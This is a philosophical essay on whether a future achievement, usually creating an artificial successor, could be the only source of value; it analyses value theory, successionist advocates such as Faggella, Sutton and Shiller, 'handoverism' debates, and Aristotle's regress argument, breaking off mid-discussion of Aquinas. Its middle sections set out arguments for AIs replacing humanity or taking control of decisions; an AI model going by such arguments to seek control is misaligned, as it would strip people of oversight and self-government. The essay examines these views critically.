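# Whether a Single Achievement Could Be the Only Source of Value in the Long-Term Future

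## What the claim says

The sole-source view is a position in value theory, the branch of philosophy concerned with what is good or bad and why. It holds that only one thing in all of history is good for its own sake, that this thing is an achievement still to come, and that nothing good or bad happens until then. The usual candidate is the creation of a successor, an artificial being or civilisation that would take over humanity's role in shaping the future. People who say that the one point of history is to create such a successor may hold this view, or they may mean something much milder.

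The difference shows up in a comparison of four possible histories:

- History A: people live well for many thousands of years, and then they create a successor.
- History B: people live in misery for just as long, and then they create a successor exactly like the one in History A.
- History C: people live as well as they do in History A, but nobody ever creates a successor, and humanity dies out.
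- History D: people live in misery, nobody ever creates a successor, and humanity dies out.

Most readers will think A is better than B, because both end in the same place and A gets there without the famine and the grief. For the same reason, C looks better than D. The sole-source view implies that both judgments are wrong. A and B contain the same achievement and nothing else that counts, so A = B. C and D don't contain it, so neither has any value, and C = D = 0. The view also implies that B is better than C, even though B consists of ages of misery before the successor appears and C consists of ages of happiness without one.

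The odd ranking shows how much the view requires us to accept, but it doesn't refute the view, because the ordinary judgment may be wrong. Several of the view's terms also need definitions before anyone can argue about it properly.

### Value for its own sake

Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good that they get what they need, which may be good because it gives them pleasure. If we keep asking why, we eventually reach an answer that doesn't depend on anything further, and whatever that answer names has final value.

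In a chain like this, only the last link adds value to the world. The earlier links are useful as a way of reaching it, so nothing of value would be lost if somebody found a shorter route. On the sole-source view, the successor is the last link and all of human life belongs to the earlier ones. Friendship is then good insofar as it helps to bring the successor about, and otherwise neither good nor bad. Skipping it would lose nothing of value if the successor came about anyway. In History C no successor ever comes, so friendship doesn't have even this instrumental value.

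Many philosophers write "intrinsic value" when they mean final value, which blurs two distinctions that Korsgaard (1996) separates in *Two distinctions in goodness*, a paper from 1983. The first is between final and instrumental goods, or ends and means. The second is between intrinsic goods, which have their goodness in themselves, and extrinsic goods, which get it from somewhere else. If she is right to keep these distinctions apart, a thing can be good for its own sake and still owe its goodness to its relations with other things.

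Most of the standard examples are memorabilia. Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, uses the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Another pen could be physically identical but lack that history. Kagan also leaves open the possibility that a thing's usefulness is part of what makes it good for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, use a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Miles Tucker argues in *The pen, the dress, and the coat* (2016) that such objects cannot have final value.

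A successor could be like the pen in that its value depends partly on its history. It might be good for its own sake partly because human beings made it, in which case an identical machine that came together by chance would be worth less. This is consistent with the sole-source view, because the human past would help to explain why the successor is good without having any value of its own.

The word "source" also needs care, because one thing can be the source of all value while other things are good as ends too. Kant held a view of this kind. He thought that a good will is the condition on which everything else is good or, in Korsgaard's words, that goodness "flows into the world from the good will" (quoted in the blog post *Distinguished Distinctions*, 2007). But he did not think that a good will is the only thing good as an end. Langton (2007) explains in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*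 that, for Kant, happiness has value when it accompanies a good will, chiefly because the happy person then deserves it.

The sole-source view is stronger than that, because it requires the achievement to be the only thing with final value, not just a condition for other things to have value. Suppose the successor took the place of the good will in Kant's structure. The happiness in History A would then be good because the successor arrives, while the happiness in History C would be worth nothing. And A would be better than B, which defenders of the sole-source view deny.

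Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen find another ambiguity here. Someone's preferences might be what makes things valuable at all, while each thing is valuable for its own features. Similarly, the conventions of chess make moves legal at all, but the position on the board explains why a particular move is legal. So a person could call the successor the source of all value and mean only that the successor's preferences will settle what is good. This is very different from the sole-source view, because a successor might well prefer that people long dead had been happy, and then their happiness would have been good.

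None of these definitions concern what people care about. Langton points out that penicillin was useful for millennia before anyone knew it. A child can also love a tattered teddy bear for its own sake although the bear has no value. On the sole-source view, roughly the same is true of anyone who loves a friend for the friend's own sake, because the friend is not a source of value.

### What has the value, and when

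A bearer of value is the thing that has the value, such as an experience, a life, an event or a whole history. Philosophers disagree about which sorts of thing qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists properties, states of affairs, facts and concrete things such as lives among the candidates. Most of that dispute makes no difference here, but it does matter what "the achievement" refers to. It could be the event of creating the successor, the successor itself, or the successor's entire later career, including all its experiences and discoveries over what might be a billion years.

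If the value lies in those billions of years of separate experiences, they are one achievement in name only. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) contains a similar complaint that if "well-being" is shorthand for pleasure, health and a few other things, a theory on which well-being is the only value actually has several values. A defender of the sole-source view therefore has to treat the achievement as a single thing that is valuable as a whole.

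If the successor has final value, then presumably a history that contains the successor has final value too, which makes two bearers where the sole-source view allows only one. Bradley (2021), in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, uses the standard remedy. Suppose that Connie and Tatjana are each happy to degree 10, so that the combination is worth 20. It would be a mistake to add this 20 to the two 10s to get 40, because the combination has its value only through its parts. Bradley calls the value of each woman's happiness basic and the value of the combination derivative. The sole-source view is best read as a claim about basic final value, which allows History A to have value as long as all of it comes from the achievement.

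This reading rules out saying that A is a finer history than B, taken as a whole, even though nothing in A's good era has any value. G. E. Moore held that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, which would make that position possible. But the history would then have some value that doesn't come from the achievement, so the achievement would no longer be the only bearer of value. Someone who talks of "the point of history" may be assuming, without saying so, that history as a whole has such value. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) distinguishes what a person is ultimately concerned about from what adds value to something larger. If the ultimate concern is that history should go well, and the successor matters because it makes history go well, it is still an open question whether happy centuries also help.

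Value is realised at the time its basic bearer occurs. Bradley holds that the value of a time for a person depends on the basic goods and bads that occur then, and this account extends his view from well-being to value in general. Ord similarly plots the value of humanity at each instant as a curve in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, and takes the value of the future to be the area under it. This makes the further assumption that the values of moments can be added up. David Velleman asks in *Well-Being and Time* whether a good life is just a string of good years, and one can ask the same about a good history.

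A pleasure has value at the time it occurs. The timing is harder to settle if what is good for people is getting what they want. Bradley (2016), in *Well-Being at a Time*, considers someone who now wants humans to visit Mars, where the visit happens in 2400, centuries after that person's death. The person can't benefit in 2400, because nobody fares well when dead. It is also implausible that the person benefits at the time of the wish, since a girl who longs to be an astronaut and becomes one decades later did not have a wonderful childhood for that reason. Bradley thinks that people who hold this theory should say that the benefit comes only while the desire and its object exist together, which means that the person in the Mars example never benefits.

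The same puzzle arises for anyone today who hopes for a successor. If a fulfilled wish has its value at the time of the wish, something good is already happening, provided the successor eventually comes, whereas Bradley's answer implies that this good is not happening now.

### Two claims, and how they are related

The sole-source view combines two claims. Let a be the achievement, T the time when it is complete (so that the successor exists), and V(x) the basic final value of any thing x, which may be positive, negative or zero.

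- The exclusivity claim: only the achievement has final value. V(a) > 0, and V(x) = 0 for every x other than a.
- The nothing-before claim: no final value, positive or negative, is realised before the achievement. V(x) = 0 for every x that occurs before T.

C and D both get zero because the successor never comes, so every moment counts as "before". The zeros apply to bad things as well as good ones. A different but also stark view is that the achievement is the only good thing while pain is still bad. Someone who held it would rank A above B and put D below zero.

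The exclusivity claim implies the nothing-before claim only if the achievement lies wholly in the future. The strict view therefore needs the extra assumption that no part of a happens before T. For example, if only a finished cathedral matters, there is nothing of value on the site until the last stone is in place, but if its construction is what matters, the valuable thing began with the first stone. Similarly, suppose the one valuable thing in history is the whole project of making a successor, and that project began long ago. Then the exclusivity claim would be true and the nothing-before claim false, because part of the achievement, and of its value, would fall before T.

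Believing that nothing has value yet does not commit a person to believing that a single achievement is the only source of value. They can also believe that, once the successor exists, joy, knowledge and friendship will each be good for their own sake. On Ord's graph, the curve would stay at zero until T and could take any shape afterwards.

Histories A to D don't distinguish the two claims, because A and B have the same ending, and either claim on its own gives A = B and C = D = 0. The claims can give different results if A instead ends with human beings still living happily alongside the successor. This change would make no difference to A's value under the exclusivity claim, but it might make A the best of the four under the nothing-before claim.

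### One kind of value or one thing that has it

Value monism is the view that there is only one basic kind of final value, and value pluralism is the view that there are several, none reducible to another. Philosophers have long disagreed about which is right. The sole-source view sounds like an extreme form of monism, so a monist may seem to be already close to accepting it.

This is a mistake, because monism limits the number of kinds of value, whereas the exclusivity claim limits the number of bearers. Hedonism, the best-known monist theory, holds that only pleasure is good for its own sake and only pain is bad for its own sake. In Bradley's terms, the basic bearers are individual episodes of pleasure and pain, and billions of people have had them. If hedonism is true, the pleasure a child took in swimming three thousand years ago has final value in just the way that any pleasure of a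 successor would. So hedonism contradicts both halves of the sole-source view, and hedonists will rank A above B and C above D.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone accepts, as hedonists do, that there are many bearers of value. Moore, for example, believed in a single property of goodness that many different things have in varying degrees. Some philosophers are monists in another sense, because they think that only one category of thing, such as facts, can have value. They too allow for any number of valuable things in that category.

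The sole-source view also does not require monism, the view that there is just one kind of value. Its defender could think that the successor's knowledge and happiness make it good in two irreducibly different ways, and that nothing else in history is good in either way. So even a completely successful argument for monism does not support the exclusivity claim without a further reason to think that this one kind of value is found in only one place.

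### Weaker claims that resemble it

In 1791 Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian student of Kant's work, wrote to him in despair after a love affair ended. In the letter, which Langton quotes, the man she loved had contained all that is worthwhile in her eyes, and "everything else was in comparison just rubbish, cheap trinkets". The first claim implies that the rest of the world was worth nothing, whereas the comparison to cheap trinkets leaves open that it was worth a little.

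It is just as easy to slide between the two when the subject is a successor. Each of the following claims is compatible with the judgment that A is better than B, so none of them is the sole-source view:

- The achievement is necessary: no history can go well overall without it, although other things have final value too.
- The achievement outweighs the rest: it has so much more value than everything else that the rest rarely affects a choice, though it still counts.
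- The achievement has lexical priority: any amount of it beats any amount of other goods, which then only break ties, much as W. D. Ross ranked virtue above pleasure.
- The achievement gives value to earlier lives: what people did and suffered beforehand becomes good, or better, because of what it eventually led to.

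## What advocates of an artificial successor value

People who want humanity to create a successor rarely say which of these claims they accept, but they do explain why they think a successor would be good. We can infer a fair amount from those reasons about what they think has value.

In September 2025 some advocates of an artificial successor met at the New York Academy of Sciences for an invitation-only symposium on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Dan Faggella, who researches the AI market, organised it, and the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed. Sigal Samuel attended and described the event in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*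 (Vox, 2026).

The guests also disagreed about what should happen to human beings. Transhumanists wanted to improve the species and keep some version of it going, while posthumanists wanted descendants who would no longer be human. A biologist hoped that AI would work out how to merge with people, although he expected only a select group to survive. A researcher from a large AI company said he wouldn't mind if humans died out, because AI systems learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. He seems to assume that something human is worth preserving.

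### What Faggella, Moravec, Sutton and de Garis say

In his talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He said AI might carry the flame much further and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine. If so, he asked, shouldn't we let it? He dismissed questions that would "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes".

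The flame in this picture is already burning, so the world already contains value, which contradicts the nothing-before claim. Humans already have some of that value, which contradicts the exclusivity claim. Some of Faggella's other remarks are harsher. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him describing a kind of AI that is "above man as man is above rodents" and saying it would be a "dumbass ending for earth life" if apes like us went on forever. Ranking AI above humans doesn't imply that humans have no value, since most people who rank humans above rats still think it is bad to torture a rat. The remark about the ending fits the weaker claim that the achievement is necessary for history to go well. None of these statements asserts either half of the sole-source view.

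Hans Moravec, a roboticist, is known for the idea that intelligent machines would be our "mind children", the title of his 1988 book. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, Moravec says the prospect alarms him less than it alarms many people, because the machines would be "ourselves in more potent form". This remark supports neither claim. If being a more potent form of ourselves makes the machines good, then the less potent form has presumably been good too. Parents who are happy for their children to inherit their home don't usually conclude that their own lives were worthless, and they may think that having children made those lives better, as John Danaher argues about artificial offspring.

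Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest award in his field, also compares AIs to children. According to an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether a parent would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". This is not the sole-source view. Someone can think that nothing is sacred about the French language without thinking that every French novel is worthless. Sutton denies that value has to be human, and he may think that human lives matter much less than the lives of future AIs, but he doesn't say that human lives have no value or that value starts with the AIs.

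Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, imagines a war in *The Artilect War* (2005) between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines even if this endangers humanity, and "Terrans", who are prepared to fight to stop them. De Garis sympathises with the Cosmists but dreads a war that could kill billions of people. On the sole-source view, those deaths would be bad only because they might delay the machines. His dilemma makes much more sense if he thinks that the machines would outweigh humanity but that human lives still count. He too therefore seems to hold neither claim.

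A different idea comes from effective accelerationism, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022. Vox reports that he describes it as having faith in the universe's drive toward increasingly intelligent systems, with "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". If this drive is what has value, then something valuable existed long before anyone built a computer. A follower who thought that nothing else was good for its own sake would accept something close to the exclusivity claim but reject the nothing-before claim. Verdon's lack of allegiance to biology doesn't commit him to either.

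These remarks show that a person can be enthusiastic about a successor, and even calm about human extinction, without holding the sole-source view. But a few public remarks can't establish what a whole movement believes, and someone may hold the view in private or in a less famous essay.

### Taking control and having experiences

Sutton's question about the button concerns who should be in charge, which is a separate question from whose lives matter. An AI could run the world while billions of people go on living their lives. It would have taken control without replacing the beings whose experiences make the world good or bad. The reverse could also happen. People might decide, one family at a time, to raise artificial children instead of biological ones, until no human beings (and, let's suppose, no animals) were left. Humans would have made every decision themselves, but AIs would be the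 only beings with experiences.

People can also give AI more or less control. At the mild end, they might let AI systems run parts of the government because the systems don't take bribes. At the other end is the view that humans shouldn't make any important decisions, even about their own lives. In 2026 critics began to call plans to let AIs take charge "handoverism", and *Being Against Handoverism* covers the dispute from the critics' side. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* recounts an Axios report that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, who runs the company, called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will.

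Most arguments for giving an AI control are instrumental, based on the claim that its decisions would have better results. Someone could accept even the extreme version purely because they want humans to be happy. So we can infer very little about what a person thinks has final value from their willingness to hand over control.

The proposal to replace today's conscious beings with AIs depends much more directly on a theory of value. Its defenders think a world in which only AIs feel anything could be good, and perhaps better than ours. Faggella's argument requires the AIs to feel something, because if an unconscious AI took control and outlived us, what he wants to preserve would be lost.

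The blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* considers consciousness, separate individuality, art, philosophy and curiosity as features that could make a successor worth having. Human beings already have all of these. If a successor's music would be good because of what it is like to make and hear it, then Bronze Age music was good for the same reason. The ordinary reasons for wanting a successor therefore count against the sole-source view, because they appeal to things that existed long before any successor. An advocate could avoid this problem by finding a valuable feature that no human being has ever had, or by not starting from a theory of value at all, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's early argument for building a superintelligence to discover what matters.

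Critics of replacement doubt that anyone can write down all the features that make something valuable. Suppose someone offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and mechanical birds. You object that real plants smell nice and rustle in the wind, so he offers plastic ones that smell nicer and rustle more. He can match every feature you mention, yet you may reasonably suspect that you are losing something. The critics think that talk of "more" happiness or "more" meaning in a world without humans has the same problem. The problem is worse when people choose a single quantity from the sciences. Complexity, on one standard mathematical definition, is greatest in random noise, and entropy is greatest when everything is a thin, dispersed gas.

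Several readers object that the forest example assumes what it is supposed to show, because a plastic forest is obviously worse. They say a better comparison would be a living forest with trees as tall as redwoods, peaches and walnuts to pick, plenty of wildlife and no ticks. The forests that Americans now love are also recent. Loggers cut down 96 per cent of the old-growth redwoods on the West Coast, and a fungus nearly wiped out the American chestnut. If earlier people were wrong to think that the forest they knew was the best possible one, we may be making the same mistake about humanity.

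This reply seems right to me only in saying that improvement is possible, but that is all it needs. The forest example is a good reason to distrust simple measures of value, but it doesn't suggest that every successor would be a plastic one. Other readers reject the choice between humans and AIs. One of them reads Faggella as asking what sort of process should shape the future, and takes "potentia", Faggella's word for what he values, to mean that life becomes more complex in a way that respects individual people. The same reader worries that permanent human control might cause enormous suffering among AIs.

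### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller published a more careful argument in 2017. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should eventually arrange our own extinction to make room for artificial creatures with better lives. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds with whatever morally relevant features we like, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love.
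2. It will be comparatively easy to make them without our faults, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. If we can make future generations much better off, and it costs us comparatively little, we ought to do it, even when our choice changes who those generations are.
4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and effort that keep human beings alive would do more good if we spent them on the artificial creatures.
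5. So, once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should bring about the extinction of humanity and let them have the resources.

Shiller takes the first two steps for granted. He admits that the possibility of conscious machines is controversial, but he expects them to be possible because he thinks artificial parts could do whatever neurons do. The second step relies on the fact that evolution selected our ancestors for survival rather than happiness, so designers could leave out traits such as joint pain and jealousy.

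Shiller does argue for the third step, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by heating the planet and making later generations miserable. Our choices about energy also affect who meets whom and which children are born, so the people who suffer from the heat would never have existed if we had chosen differently, and we can't have made them worse off. If our choice is still wrong, it must be because we chose a future with less well-being over one with more. Shiller argues that we should then have a similar reason to choose more well-being when we could leave things as they are. He adds that almost any large policy has some bad effects on the far future, so we could hardly ever justify one if preventing harm counted and providing benefits didn't.

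One could object that doing harm is worse than failing to help. Shiller doubts that this distinction matters so much, particularly when there is no fixed future that our choice would change. His doubt is reasonable, but many people will be more confident in the distinction than in his conclusion. He accepts that readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its premises.

The conclusion is also milder than it sounds. Shiller rules out force and mass suicide. Humanity would disappear as people had artificial children or as successive generations shrank, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Everyone could keep the right to have biological children. Replacement must not burden existing people too much. Shiller leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, and claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" for our species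 to do.

Shiller considers the objection that imperfection makes life better, since there is no triumph without obstacles. He replies that we could give artificial creatures obstacles too, and that it would be an amazing coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount of cancer and bad judgment. To those who would rather improve human beings, he says it is probably easier to start again than to repair a body that nobody designed for repair, and that humans would still need a lot of food and space. He concedes more on diversity, agreeing that a world full of identical happy machines would lack something. He therefore says the creatures should vary, and that we could keep a few small human communities.

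Even if this argument is persuasive, it can't support the sole-source view. It compares how well lives go, and Shiller calls human lives "quite suboptimal", not worthless. If a human generation has well-being worth 10 and an artificial one would have 50, the gain is 40 per generation, minus any loss to the people alive during the change. If human well-being counted for nothing, any amount of human misery would be acceptable to get the successor a little sooner or make it slightly more certain.

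Shiller doesn't think of the successor as one valuable thing either. He says in a note that the reasons for replacement get stronger because the benefits keep accruing to every later generation, which implies that each generation and the lives in it have value. In another note he suggests that it might be good to replace wild animals too, because their lives contain so much suffering. That suffering is bad now, contrary to the nothing-before claim. He should therefore agree with most people that History A is better than History B, and History C better than History D.

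### From better lives to replacement

Even if better lives are possible, that alone doesn't make it permissible to replace the present ones. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that some beings are replaceable, meaning that it can be permissible to kill one painlessly if we create another whose life will be at least as good. He thinks this is true of animals that aren't self-aware but not of persons, because they want to go on living. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, agrees that persons are not replaceable but thinks Singer's explanation fails.

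A person's desire to live can seemingly be weighed against other goods, so enough happiness in new lives might outweigh it. Singer answered that satisfying a new desire only cancels the negative value of creating it, since we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is water around. McMahan objects that we begin life without the kinds of desires that later give us reasons to go on. If satisfying each new one only returned us to zero, satisfying desires could never make a life good. And if Singer relies on happiness to explain why lives are worth starting, he has to let happiness compete with desires, so the happiness of new lives could again outweigh a person's desire to live.

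On McMahan's alternative view, the strength of your interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and on how closely you are connected, psychologically, with the later self who gets it. Adults normally have strong connections with their later selves, so they have a strong interest in staying alive. McMahan also thinks that we have a stronger reason to serve an existing individual's interest than to produce the same benefit by creating somebody new. Saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80 and creating a person who will live to 60 both provide sixty years of life, but few people would think that our reasons to do them are equally strong.

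This is still insufficient, because enough new people might outweigh one existing person. McMahan therefore adds moral constraints against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. He doesn't regard these constraints as absolute, and concedes that replacing a person could in principle be permissible in extreme conditions, though he thinks it never is in practice.

McMahan's argument against a violent takeover is decisive for anyone who shares his premises. It is much weaker against Shiller's proposal, because Shiller wants nobody to be killed. His scenario is mostly a choice between two possible next generations, one human and one artificial, and neither has an interest in living because neither exists yet. McMahan also believes there is a moral reason to create a better-off individual rather than a worse-off one, and even a reason to create a well-off individual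 rather than nobody. His view therefore gives some support to peaceful replacement.

It also makes that version harder to justify than simply adding up benefits would suggest. Many people now alive want children and grandchildren, and some want humanity to continue long after they are dead. If the interests of existing people count for more than equal benefits to people we might create, then disappointing them may not be the "comparatively low cost" that Shiller's principle requires. McMahan warns that judgments about cases where the same number of people will exist either way don't automatically apply to cases where the numbers differ. That warning applies to Shiller's case, since artificial creatures that need fewer resources would probably far outnumber the humans they replaced.

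### Loyalty to one's own kind

Some opponents of replacement grant that artificial lives could be better, but they prefer their own kind and think they are entitled to. A mother wouldn't have her son sterilised so that cleverer strangers could take his place, even if she were sure they would enjoy life more. These opponents can accept great changes to the species if they happen slowly enough, with each generation raising the next and approving of the direction. Our chimpanzee-like ancestors also turned into us in small steps. But these opponents value every generation in the series for its own sake, not just for its descendants.

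Successionists reply that evolution also gave us a desire to hurt our rivals, which we try hard not to act on, so having a preference does not prove that we should follow it. Shiller similarly compares attachment to our species with well-known biases in favour of one's own sex or race. Opponents can answer that the desire to hurt people ruins other things we care about, whereas people can love their families without ruining anything. This difference often holds, but perhaps not here, because if there is only room for humans or for happier beings, a preference for humans conflicts with a general wish for happiness.

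Another reply is that "one's own kind" may include more than our biological descendants. Adoptive parents love children who don't share their genes, and we might come to love an artificial being in the same way, especially if it grew up among us. The disagreement would then be about which successors qualify. I don't think this defeats the appeal to loyalty, because most important categories, including friendship, have vague edges. But it does suggest that the objection is more to a successor with no real connection to us than to successors in general.

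Some opponents argue that we do nothing bad by not creating happy machines, because the machines won't be around to regret it. Successionists answer that the machines would be glad to exist if we made them. Both sides agree that it would be bad to create someone whose life is pure misery, which is a problem for a theory that counts only the interests of people who will exist whatever we choose. McMahan rejects that kind of theory because it implies that, apart from the effects on others, we have no reason not to create the miserable person.

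Partiality is mostly a claim about what we may choose, not about which outcomes are better. A father who rescues his daughter from a fire before two strangers needn't think that her survival is the better outcome. Similarly, someone could agree with Shiller that a world of artificial creatures would contain more well-being and still refuse to help bring it about. A defender of the sole-source view could also admit that we love our families for their own sake but deny that our love gives them final value, just as a child's love doesn't give final value to a teddy bear.

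Samuel goes further in Vox, claiming that value is always value to someone and that human beings are valuable to themselves. If she is right, human lives already have value and the sole-source view is false. But anyone who believes things can be good even if no one values them will reject her starting point, so it needs its own argument.

### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit is more interested in why people find succession attractive. Those who build powerful AI have usually heard that it could be disastrous, which is uncomfortable because nearly everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. The discomfort goes away if they believe that replacing humanity would be wonderful, since they are then helping to bring about something good. He thinks such ideas also derive partly from older ones, including disgust at human cruelty, the fight against racism and the belief that progress is inevitable.

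Kulveit explicitly sets aside whether the ideas are true, though he believes they are false and dangerous. In an appendix he gives separate reasons for that belief, for example that most people want their children to inherit the future and that humanity could still become much wiser. His account of how the ideas spread doesn't add to those reasons, since people who believe something because it comforts them may still be right, either by luck or because they also have good arguments. At most, the account gives a builder of AI who finds the case for succession convincing a reason to check it again.

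One commenter complained that it is bad form to explain opponents' views by their psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same post about the spread of concern for AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar worries about the belief that AI will lead to doom, and that he had many notes on it.

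## Whether every pursuit must lead to one final end

Most of the reasons people give for wanting a successor appeal to goods that already exist, such as consciousness and happiness, so they can't show that the successor is the only good. A much older argument doesn't depend on any particular good. It starts from the fact that we do one thing for the sake of another, and seems to show that everything we do must have a single end. If it worked, a defender of the sole-source view could then argue that the successor is that end.

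The argument comes from the fourth century BC. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, notices that some crafts serve others. People make bridles for the sake of riding, cavalry ride for the sake of strategy, and generals plan for the sake of victory. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, he says, the series would never stop and "our desire would be empty and vain". We can write out the argument that many readers have found in this passage as follows:

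1. We want each thing for its own sake, for the sake of something else, or for both reasons.
2. If a chain of reasons never reached anything that we want for its own sake, it would go on without end, and the desires in it would be pointless.
3. Our desires are not pointless.
4. So every chain of reasons ends in something that we want for its own sake.
5. So there is one thing, wanted for its own sake, in which all the chains end.
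6. That thing is the chief good.

### From every chain to one end

The second step overlooks a possibility that Vranas (2005) raises in *Aristotle on the Best Good*: a finite chain of reasons can have no last link, because it can go round in a circle. Someone might exercise to stay healthy, stay healthy to keep working, and work to pay for the gym. If he enjoys none of this, his desires do look empty, because he could get everything in the circle without getting anything he really wants. But if he also likes his work, he wants something for its own sake, as step 4 requires, even though he also wants it to pay for the gym. So circles refute only the stronger claim that every chain must end in something we want *solely* for its own sake.

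The serious problem is step 5. Consider a woman with three projects:

- She saves money to buy a train ticket, and she wants the ticket so that she can see her brother.
- She learns Greek to read Homer.
- She goes to the dentist to get rid of a toothache.

The three chains end in different things, each of which she wants for its own sake: her brother's company, the *Iliad* and freedom from pain. She doesn't visit her brother in order to read Homer, and she would want the toothache gone even if she had no brother. Steps 1 to 4 are all true of her, but step 5 is false.

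Logicians call this mistake a quantifier shift. Let P(x, y) mean that we pursue x for the sake of y, where y can be x itself if we pursue x for its own sake. From

∀x ∃y P(x, y): for everything we pursue, there is something for the sake of which we pursue it,

it doesn't follow that

∃y ∀x P(x, y): there is something for the sake of which we pursue everything.

Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, gives a simpler example. Every father has a child, but no single child is the child of every father.

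Also, hardly anyone's chains end in a successor. If we asked the woman why she wants the toothache gone, she wouldn't say that it will help bring about an artificial civilisation. A defender of the sole-source view could reply that people want the wrong things, but the regress argument starts from what people actually want, so a defender who dismisses most of those wants can't also rely on it.

### Whether Aristotle made the mistake

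Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle made this mistake. G. E. M. Anscombe and Peter Geach accused him of it, as did Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*. The usual defence is that Aristotle's sentence begins with "if". Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, says that Aristotle need not be trying to prove that there is only one end we desire for itself. Aristotle may just be saying that if there were such an end, knowing what it is would help us to live well, as a target helps an archer. A few chapters later Aristotle allows that there may be several ends of action, in which case the good we are looking for will be all of them.

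Ackrill objected that if Aristotle is only supposing that there is a single end, it is irrelevant to add, in the remark about infinity, that we don't choose everything for the sake of something else. Vranas has a good answer, which he develops from a paper by Michael Wedin. Suppose that we pursue everything for the sake of an end, a, and that there is at least one end we don't pursue for the sake of anything further. We pursue everything other than a for the sake of a, so only a could be an end we don't pursue for the sake of anything further. There can't be a second end, b, for the sake of which we pursue everything, because we would then pursue a for the sake of b. So a is unique. Without the remark about infinity, there could be two ends that we pursue for the sake of each other, and neither would be the best good.

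This reasoning is valid, but it assumes that we pursue everything for the sake of one end, and the woman with the three projects has no such end. Green also reads the sentence as a conditional, and thinks Aristotle later supplies what is missing by arguing that happiness meets the conditions. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* sets out another reading, in which Aristotle has in mind a branching tree of activities with one highest good at the top, and accepts that there may be more than one tree. All these defences clear him of the fallacy, but only by giving up the idea that the regress proves there is a single end.

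The hierarchy of crafts might fill the gap. If every craft ultimately served one craft at the top, and that craft had one end, we would pursue everything for the sake of that end. Aristotle puts politics at the top because it decides which of the other sciences a city should have. Hardie replies that this is far too simple. Riding has uses outside war, and people enjoy it for itself. Two crafts can also serve each other, since riders use bridles and a bridle-maker may ride to work.

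Someone could draw up a similar hierarchy for history, in which farming feeds, medicine heals and schools train the engineers who eventually build a successor. Perhaps these activities all contribute to it, but a farmer in ancient Egypt wasn't growing wheat for the sake of a successor. Even if his wheat helped produce one, that contribution wasn't necessarily the only good thing about feeding his family.

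Even a sound argument for a chief good wouldn't show that there is only one good. Aristotle thinks we want wealth and flutes only for the sake of other things. He thinks we want honour, pleasure, reason and virtue partly for the sake of happiness, but also for themselves, since we would choose them even if nothing came of them. He calls happiness the most final end because we never want it for the sake of anything else. The sole-source view treats everything that happens before the successor arrives as valuable only as a means, as Aristotle treats wealth and flutes.

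In *Degrees of Finality and the Highest Good in Aristotle*, Richardson (1992) contrasts two ancient ideas of an ultimate end. Stoics and Neoplatonists treated it as the source of value, so that other things are good because they contribute to it or participate in it. Aristotle treated it mainly as an aim that guides what we do. The sole-source view is closer to the Stoic and Neoplatonic idea but goes further, since a thing that participates in the ultimate end may be good in its own right.

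### Aquinas on one last end

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, argued explicitly for the step that the regress leaves out. In *Man's Ultimate End*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he argues that everything we do deliberately is for the sake of some end, and later asks whether a human life has a last end. He distinguishes the order in which we intend things from the order in which we do them. A last end comes first in the order of intending, because it makes us want the means. Without it, "nothing would be desired". Something must also come first in the order of doing, or we would never begin. Aquinas has so far repeated Aristotle's regress argument and added a second one about action, which together show only that each chain of means and ends has a first step and a last end.

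He then gives three reasons why one person can't have several last ends at once.

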